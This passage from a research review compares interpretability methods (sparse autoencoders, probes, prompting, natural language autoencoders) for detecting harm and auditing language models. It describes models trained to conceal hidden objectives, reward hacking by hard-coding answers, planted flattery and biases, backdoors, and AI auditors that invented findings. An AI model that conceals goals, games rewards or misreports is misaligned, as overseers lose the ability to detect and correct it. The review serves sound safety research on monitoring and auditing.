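Some benchmarks compare white-box methods with each other, usually sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with probes. Both read a model's activations, so the comparison shows which reads them better, and probes have mostly won. Other benchmarks compare a white-box method with one that doesn't require access to the model's internals, such as prompting the model, fine-tuning it, or having a second model read the text. (Fine-tuning does change the model's weights, but the person doing it only has to supply examples of good answers.) The results of these comparisons depend on the task. Prompting beats white-box methods at steering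 a model towards a chosen topic. At detection, probes trained on plenty of labelled examples usually match or beat a simple prompt, but there have been few proper tests against stronger black-box methods.

Most detection studies measure performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example that has the property than to a randomly chosen example that lacks it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. If two dangerous requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the dangerous request scores higher in three of the four possible dangerous-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The measure needs no threshold, which makes methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a method would raise at the threshold a developer chose.

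### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford, includes both comparisons. It tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts in two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from a public list of labels for SAE features in those models, so an SAE feature supposedly existed for every concept. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training passages that contained it, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary passages that did not. The test set also included harder negatives, which were passages that used a related word in a different sense.

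To test prompting as a detector, the researchers had a separate language model read each passage and rate how strongly the concept was present. To test it as a steering method, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept and put it before the user's request. The averages over both models were as follows.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
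| Fine-tuning by learned edits to activations (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning by a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained both to detect and to steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
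| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The best three detectors were statistically indistinguishable, and all of them used labelled examples to find a single direction. Counting words also scored highly, which is a reason to doubt the test. GPT-4o mini wrote the passages with the concept and Gemma wrote most of those without it, so a detector could get part of its score by telling the two models' writing apart.

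For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it responded to the user's request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but if any rating is 0, the answer scores 0. A model steered so strongly towards the Golden Gate Bridge that it ignores a question about boiling eggs therefore scores 0. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering vector, used half of the requests to choose the best one, and scored it on the other half.

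Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5 per cent of the concepts, counting ties as half. Its lead over ReFT-r1, the best activation method, was also much wider in the larger model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's fell from about 0.57 to 0.52. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect steering vectors to catch up as models improve.

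The linear probe was among the best detectors and nearly the worst steering method, which supports the warning that probes can find correlations without finding causes.

The table also shows mixed results for the two research traditions. Top-down methods mostly did well at detection, but linear artificial tomography, the reading technique from the paper that named representation engineering, did not. This benchmark and the detection studies below test the bottom-up tradition only through SAEs and single neurons, not attribution graphs.

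#### A partial comeback for SAEs

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results. The labels came from an automatic system that tends to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched SAE features to the tags those features tracked best. After discarding features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each.

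With these labels, SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B matched the LoRA score from *AxBench* at several of the sites, but still scored below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score came from the original 500 concepts, and the researchers didn't rerun it with the new labels. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old, probably because the new ones named simpler topics, so LoRA might have improved too. Still, SAE steering went from far behind LoRA to roughly level with it when researchers chose features more carefully.

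Steering may not need a trained tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone, a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, tested individual neurons from open-weight models. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires, so it already works like a small steering vector. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them and what they contribute to the output, without labelled examples. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

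This supports Cammarata's case for going back to neurons and makes it harder to justify training an SAE for steering. It does not narrow the gap to prompting, because matching other steering methods is a weaker result than matching prompting.

Prompting is hard to beat partly because developers train models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen say the comparison can seem unfair for that reason, though they accept that it matters for most practical uses. They describe steering with features as a kind of controlled damage to the model. A developer who wants a chatbot to mention baseball should just ask it to. Steering is more useful for safety where prompting is unreliable, for example when a user has found a prompt that overrides the developer's instructions or when a model conceals what it is doing, but *AxBench* tests neither situation.

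### Sparse autoencoders against probes

The widest comparison of SAEs with probes covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper put a headline on its front page or whether one sentence follows from another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and trained classifiers on the activations at the last token. Their SAE probe first converts the activation into features and keeps the 16 or 128 whose average strength differs most between the two answers. If features represent real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. This advantage should show up when the data are bad, so the researchers tested training sets that were very small, imbalanced or wrongly labeled, and test texts of a different kind from the training texts.

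The "quiver of arrows" test measures whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's ordinary methods improves results. The practitioner starts with five methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and scores it on separate test data. The process is then repeated with SAE probes among the options. Because the method is chosen on validation data, nobody can train dozens of SAE probes and report whichever happened to do best on the test.

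With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. There was also no meaningful gain when training sets were small or imbalanced. Validation data are a poor guide to test performance when labels are wrong or texts have been changed, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The SAE probe had no advantage, and it often did worse on changed texts.

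In one failure, an SAE feature that seemed to represent a concept was closer to a feature for the English words "living room". It detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which used a task closer to safety. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). The training set had 4,046 examples. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, and it included harmless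 requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new kinds of data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 features could, and they did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but they fell behind the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of that gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar data and 0.048 lower on new data, so the reconstruction had lost information the probe needed in unfamiliar cases.

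These results, and similar ones from other groups, led the team to pull back from SAEs. They also showed the team how well linear probes work. A classifier that takes little compute had performed almost perfectly on a task that looked complicated, and the team suggested using such classifiers to monitor leading models.

The main evidence on the other side is OpenAI's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), in which SAE probes on GPT-4o generally beat ordinary probes at detecting harassment, violence and false answers. However, the SAE probes had an advantage because they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, whereas the ordinary probes used only the last token. Taking the highest values of raw activations doesn't work well, because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its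 own.

Kantamneni and colleagues had examined this problem. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2 per cent of tasks when all the probes read only the last token. That rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use the whole text. The researchers then improved how the baselines used the whole text by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. Tillman and Mossing did not include such a probe, so their result may be due more to how the methods combined tokens than to SAE features.

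Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputes that comparing probes with SAEs means comparing two interpretability methods. In a discussion of the Google DeepMind results, he argued that a probe used purely as a classifier is a non-interpretability baseline, since nobody uses the direction it finds. In his view, a probe outperforming an SAE should lower one's estimate of how much interpretability as a whole is needed. That follows if "interpretability" means explaining models. But for an engineer deciding whether to build tools that read activations, the same result is a reason to build them, because probes need those tools as much as SAEs do.

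### Probes against methods that read text

*AxBench* reports nearly equal concept-detection scores for probes (0.940) and prompting (0.929). The probes were trained on 144 labelled examples for each concept, while the prompted model was given none.

Tillman and Mossing compared probes with a prompting baseline, varying the number of labelled examples. For the baseline, they showed GPT-4o a passage, asked a question such as whether it contained violence, and compared the scores the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. This was hard to beat with few labelled examples, but with enough of them all the main kinds of probe could do better, and they did much better on false answers to obscure factual questions. The method that made the best use of labels was prompted probing, a hybrid that uses the same question but trains a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt instead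 of reading its answer.

Tillman and Mossing also tried linear artificial tomography, which uses no labels, and found that it did no better than asking GPT-4o directly. In the original representation engineering work, reading truthfulness from Llama 2's activations had worked better than asking the model. They suggest that GPT-4o's greater ability may explain the difference. If so, some white-box methods will lose their advantage as models get better at answering the question directly.

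Fine-tuning is the alternative with the least evidence. Tillman and Mossing did not test it, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matches or slightly beats their best methods on the moderation tasks. They also say they put little work into their prompts and did not let the model reason before answering. Their results therefore show that probes beat a low-effort prompt without reasoning, which is a weaker claim than that probes beat black-box methods in general.

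An even simpler baseline has beaten probes at detecting hallucinations, the false statements that models produce fluently. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) put 500 trivia questions to seven models and compared probes with the models' own confidence, the probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer. Confidence detected hallucinations better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, confidence scored 0.752 and the probe 0.671. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores in the detailed results were 0.761 and 0.660, although the abstract states a larger gap. Probes did slightly better in the two smallest models.

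Roy and colleagues also tried to correct false answers by steering along the direction that separated them from true ones. They tested six strengths in each of the seven models and corrected no answers. They intervened at only one layer and one position, so a broader intervention might have worked. They see probes as having an advantage because a probe can give a warning before the model has written anything. The warning was weak, however, with an AUROC of 0.630 in Qwen2.5-7B.

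This result is hard to reconcile with the large lead that probes had in detecting GPT-4o's false answers. The models that Roy and colleagues tested are small and old by 2026 standards, and their probes were trained on only a few hundred questions, while the OpenAI probes had thousands of examples. The baselines also differ, because Roy and colleagues never asked the models whether an answer was right, and Tillman and Mossing never used the confidence of the original answer. Anyone who wants to use a probe to detect hallucinations should test it against both baselines.

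The most recent claim for probes concerns reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max). The researchers derived a direction associated with cheating from the difference in average activations on simple synthetic code examples. In ordinary internet text, the passages that strongly activated this direction included one about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, which suggests that the direction responds to more than the style of the code examples.

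According to Goodfire, the probes catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning, and having a second model judge every run would be slow and prohibitively expensive. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in both conclusions. Catching some hacks that the language model misses shows that the probes add something. Showing that they are the better detector would also require counting the hacks that only the language model caught and comparing false alarms.

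The high rate of cheating also increases the share of a probe's flags that are correct. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest runs. About 95 per cent of its flags are correct if half of all runs contain a hack, but only about 15 per cent are correct if one run in a hundred does.

### What makes a baseline fair

Much of the disagreement above comes from giving one method more help than the other, most obviously in the form of labelled data. When *AxBench* chose SAE features by their published labels, the AUROC was 0.695. When it chose features from the same SAEs using the labelled examples that the other methods had, the AUROC was 0.917. About nine tenths of the gap between the SAEs and the best detector therefore came from picking the wrong feature. Comparisons between probes and prompts should also give both methods the same data. If a probe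 gets thousands of labelled examples, the natural black-box comparison is a classifier fine-tuned on those examples. Adding examples to the prompt may not help. Tillman and Mossing tried up to 32 and saw no improvement, and on the moderation tasks more examples tended to make the results worse.

Compute is harder to equalise because methods use it at different times. The OpenAI researchers trained their SAE on activations from 136 billion tokens of text, then on another 7.7 billion tokens of chat, before it could help with any task. A linear probe needs none of this training. A developer can reasonably ignore the extra compute only if they already have an SAE for other purposes.

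The compute needed to run a monitor depends on details that accuracy tables leave out. Suppose a company wants to check a conversation of 1,000 tokens for ten kinds of harm, and each question takes 30 tokens. If part of the question comes before the conversation, the model has to process everything again for each harm, about 10,300 tokens in all. If the question comes only at the end, the model can process the conversation once and add the ten questions separately, about 1,300 tokens in all. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end worked almost as well. A plain probe on the model holding the conversation needs no extra tokens, because the activations already exist.

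The methods being compared may also need different access to the model. Probes need activations, which developers of closed models rarely share with outsiders. The confidence baseline needs the probabilities of the output tokens, and a second model used as a monitor needs only the text. The result depends heavily on whether that text includes the agent's reasoning, because a white-box method that beats a monitor shown only final answers may not beat one that also reads the reasoning.

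Researchers naturally put more effort into tuning the method they are studying, and outsiders can't easily see how much tuning each method received. A 2024 Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute it partly to a weak baseline, which took the highest value of each raw activation number across the text. Weak baselines also misled them in their own project. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe their final results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. They explain in the paper that their early conclusions in favour of SAEs no longer held once they had proper baselines. A sensible precaution is to have the baseline built by someone who expects the new method to fail.

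Finally, a fair test includes data that differs in kind from the training data. A method can do well on held-out examples from its training source by learning quirks of that source, and people who misuse a model will not stick to familiar phrasing. When Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on other languages, SAE probes held up badly compared with ordinary probes, while prompted probes held up relatively well. When they trained on single messages and tested on conversations, the methods performed much more similarly, so testing on one kind of new data is not enough to rank methods on robustness.

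### Accuracy on a fixed budget

A less accurate method can still be the better choice if it is cheap enough to run on everything. Suppose a service receives $N$ requests a day, of which $D$ are dangerous. A detector costs $c$ per request and catches a share $r$ of the dangerous requests it examines. With a daily budget $B$ and requests chosen at random when there are too many to check, the expected number caught is

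$$C = D\,r\,\min\left(1, \frac{B}{cN}\right)$$

The following numbers are invented. A service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, and has a budget of $100. A second model that reads the text costs a tenth of a cent per request, catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. A probe costs a thousandth of a cent per request, catches 80 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones.

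| Arrangement | Daily cost | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model on a random tenth | $100 | 95 | 999 |
| Probe on everything | $10 | 800 | 49,950 |
| Probe on everything, second model on what it flags | about $61 | 760 | about 500 |

The second model is better on every measure of accuracy, but the budget covers only one request in ten. Catching as many dangerous requests as the probe would require about $842. The probe alone would inconvenience nearly 50,000 innocent users, though, so it works best as a first filter. The figure of 760 assumes that the second model still catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests that the probe passes on. If the two tend to miss the same requests, the combination does better, because many of the requests that the second model would miss never reach it. Developers who put probes into production use this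 kind of arrangement.

The same arithmetic can favour black-box methods. If a company has only a few thousand high-risk requests a day, it can afford to have the best available model read them all, so the probe's low cost matters little.

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Every detection test described here starts with labelled examples of a concept that someone has already named, which favours supervised methods. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations that fits the labels, while an SAE's directions were fixed before the task existed.

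Marks therefore doubts that we can learn much about the main hopes for SAEs from such tests. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. The experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Smith and colleagues concede that they became less sure an ideal SAE should do better. But a member of the team replied that safety work needs the concept of harmful intent, and that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large deficit implies that the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

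Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found a concept of Gemma's own, one that overlaps almost entirely with harmful intent but differs at the edges from what the labellers had in mind. A test against human labels would penalise the SAE for detecting this concept, even though someone trying to predict Gemma's behaviour would want to know about it. A better test for that purpose would be to use the SAE to predict what Gemma does next, such as whether it will refuse.

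SAEs also helped researchers find problems in the datasets used in these studies, but the benchmark scores didn't measure this. While preparing its data, the Google DeepMind team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe that won. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them.

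Simpler methods could also have made some of these discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression exposed the same grammar errors, but they already knew there was something to find. A retrospective check like this shows that a baseline can reveal a problem, but not whether anyone using it would have discovered the problem.

Marks puts only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value in finding unexpected problems. He puts more in controlling a model when no available data separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues used SAE features to remove that reliance without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked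 well, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. A participant in the discussion asked whether the problem would arise in practice, since developers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

To measure how well a method discovers flaws, researchers have to plant one and test whether the method helps find it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that AI agents using their method beat baselines in one such search.

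## Blinded searches for planted goals

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Unlike in a detection benchmark, the auditors get no labelled examples, so if the flaw is a bias towards one country in discussions of foreign policy, they have to think of checking for national bias themselves. The organisers can repeat the search without a given tool to see how much that tool adds.

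### The hidden-objective game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the secret aim of pleasing its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the target, describe how the team planted this aim in two stages. The model first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included harmless biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and dangerous ones, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

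Anyone who asks this model for enough recipes will notice that it tends to add chocolate. To win, an auditor must find what connects this habit to the model's other odd habits, which is that the model knows they exploit errors in reward models.

Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. But people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test, and four teams are too few to compare tools. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced the humans with AI agents, which can start afresh on every run. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the invented paper.

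That difference suggests that the SAE may have worked as a way to search for incriminating documents. A developer who has the training data can search it directly. If a goal emerges from faint hints spread over many documents, there may be no incriminating document to find. The SAE's success is therefore weak evidence that researchers can use SAEs to read a model's goals from its activations.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

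Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are meant to put such information directly into words. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor uses that description to approximate the activation. If the approximation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

1. The researchers run text through the target and save the activation $h$ at one token and one layer.
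2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. In place of the numbers that normally represent that token, they insert $h$, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads $z$ and outputs a guess, $\hat{h}(z)$.
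4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = E\left[\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2\right]$$

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary supervised training, because the right answer, $h$, is known. Nobody knows the right description of an activation, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions, receives a reward based on how well the reconstructor does with each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that earn high rewards. In its basic form the reward is

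$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

With made-up numbers, let $h = (0.6, 0.8)$. If one description leads the reconstructor to guess $(0.8, 0.6)$, the reward is $-0.08$. If another leads it to guess $(1, 0)$, the reward is $-0.8$, so training favours the first description.

Both copies need initial training before the joint training begins, because an unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at random points, asked it to summarize what a language model would be thinking about there, and trained both copies on the summaries. Some early runs without this step degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

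Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{E\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

The summaries alone brought this to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

#### False claims in the descriptions

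A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't penalize a false addition that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. When Claude was reading about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself, because there is no equivalent way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

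An experiment can test some of those claims. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that implied a reward for even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's description did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference as a steering vector. This increased odd answers much more than a random vector did, which is good evidence that the description captured something Claude was using. However, the setup was fragile, and Claude's preference for even numbers did not seem to reproduce through the public interface.

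### The search with and without NLAs

In their May 2026 auditing test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model with the hidden objective. They built the auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game. They varied whether the agent could use an NLA, an SAE and a search of the training data. The NLA and SAE had been trained on generic text that did not include the documents about the invented paper.

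Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives success rates for agents without access to the training data. Agents with an NLA found the root cause in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, compared with under 3 per cent for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the answer, ran the NLA over it and found descriptions of the habit as a known reward-model bias.

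The benefit of NLAs depended on what training data the agent could search. With all of it available, NLAs still raised the success rate. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents, searching worked well and NLAs added nothing. Agents did better with this smaller collection because, when given all the data, they tended to assume that the problem had arisen in later training and looked there. SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. NLAs mainly helped agents see what the odd habits had in common, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

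Two features of the test may have helped the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model, as in the study's other evaluations, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Although the agent was blinded, the people who chose the layer were not. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to try several depths. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. That seems fair, since the earlier scheme undervalued such evidence, but it makes the success rates hard to compare with those of earlier experiments.

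A success rate of 12 to 15 per cent is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If runs were independent, ten of them would have a 72 to 80 per cent chance of including at least one success, compared with at most 26 per cent without the NLA. A real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a single run with a 15 per cent detection rate finds nothing. Even if the method never raises false alarms, that chance falls only to 8.6 per cent.

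The amount of output required limits how often auditors can repeat the search. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens of output. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to describe fewer tokens. They examined 4.7 million descriptions of transcripts involving concealment or prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that a model reads). On three of their four datasets, describing 5 per cent of the tokens was nearly as likely to produce a description of the threat as describing all of them. For the 10,000-token transcript, that would reduce the output to 250,000 tokens. A simple ranking based on the structure of the chat usually picked better tokens than signals from the model's own computation.

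*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) adds further auditing tests, including whether an NLA shows that a misleading hint influenced a model or that the model made something up without saying so. Results on all of the paper's tests improved early in training, but extended training made some of the auditing results worse. A set of extensions, including letting the NLA read several layers and positions together, reduced the number of false claims and improved results.

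### AuditBench

A test with a single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it and on documents that described it. Many of the models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, with a weaker and a stronger method. The two planting methods and two concealment methods give four versions of each behaviour.

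The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied openings | Black-box | 58.0% |
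| Writing the user's next message, with varied openings | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the auditor has begun, with varied openings | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tool drops the chat format and has the target continue a piece of text. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it while completing a document. Much of the benefit came from a helper model that wrote many different openings. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the success rate was no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. An auditor with only an ordinary chat window could not use this tool.

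The five white-box tools helped only on models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations. On targets with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

An SAE was useful in some cases. One target was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 with the SAE, where it saw features related to AI governance and asked about the subject. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

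Some of the white-box tools' poor results come from the agent that used them. Steering towards honesty often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Another target cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed a relevant clue, features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, so *AuditBench* measures how well a tool works with a particular auditor.

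The black-box tools also did much better on some targets than others. Continuing raw text revealed the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, probably because the task resembles their training. The SAE results in the original game have a similar problem, since they may have come from recovering the planted material. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

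These results don't show how NLAs compare with the best black-box tools, because *AuditBench* came out three months before the NLA study and did not include NLAs. The hidden objective that NLAs helped to find was first planted through synthetic documents, and behaviours planted that way were easier to find in *AuditBench*. Its conversation-trained models would be a harder test for NLAs.

### How far planted flaws resemble real ones

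Auditing games have a known answer and a control group, which investigations of real models usually lack. Whether results from the games carry over to real models depends on how closely a planted flaw resembles one that arises by accident.

There is direct evidence that planting a goal leaves traces in a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The activations differed even on the first few tokens of random text, and the researchers could infer the subject of the training from those differences. A white-box tool may therefore succeed in a blinded search by detecting recent narrow training. A flaw that developed gradually throughout a model's training might leave no such trace.

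Shone and Dunlap use such before-and-after differences, comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find the ones behind a trained behaviour. They have tried this on models with backdoors, which misbehave only when given a certain cue, on models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, and on models that picked up traits from training data that did not appear to mention them. They report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and they built auditing methods that work from the weights. The approach requires a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared, which a developer may have if the flaw arose in fine-tuning but not if it arose earlier.

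They also examined a problem that nobody had planted. Other researchers had released models that were supposed to have "unlearned" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the neurons helped to show how. Cases like this avoid the artificiality of planted flaws, but they have no official answer to check the conclusion against.

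Planted flaws can also be stranger than natural ones, in ways that favour particular methods. The model had trained on documents about reward-model biases, so its hidden objective already had a name. That suits an NLA, which has to describe what it finds in words. A goal that emerged during training might not match any familiar phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be unable to verbalise some information, such as the cue that triggers a backdoor, even when other white-box methods can detect it.

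Some differences may make the games harder. The *AuditBench* targets were trained specifically to resist questioning, and an accidental flaw might be much less well hidden. Nobody knows which kind of training best matches the flaws future models will have, so a tool that works across several kinds deserves more confidence than one whose high average comes from a single kind.

Both games also leave out models with no planted flaw, so they don't measure how often an auditor raises a false alarm. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to question models that had hidden behaviours written into their instructions. Under the first reward schemes, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. The researchers then based rewards on comparisons between pairs of investigations, and half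 of the training used targets with nothing planted. An auditor based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. Its training also carried over to the harder targets in *AuditBench*. White-box tools will therefore have to outperform auditors that are getting better at questioning models.

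### Where NLAs fit

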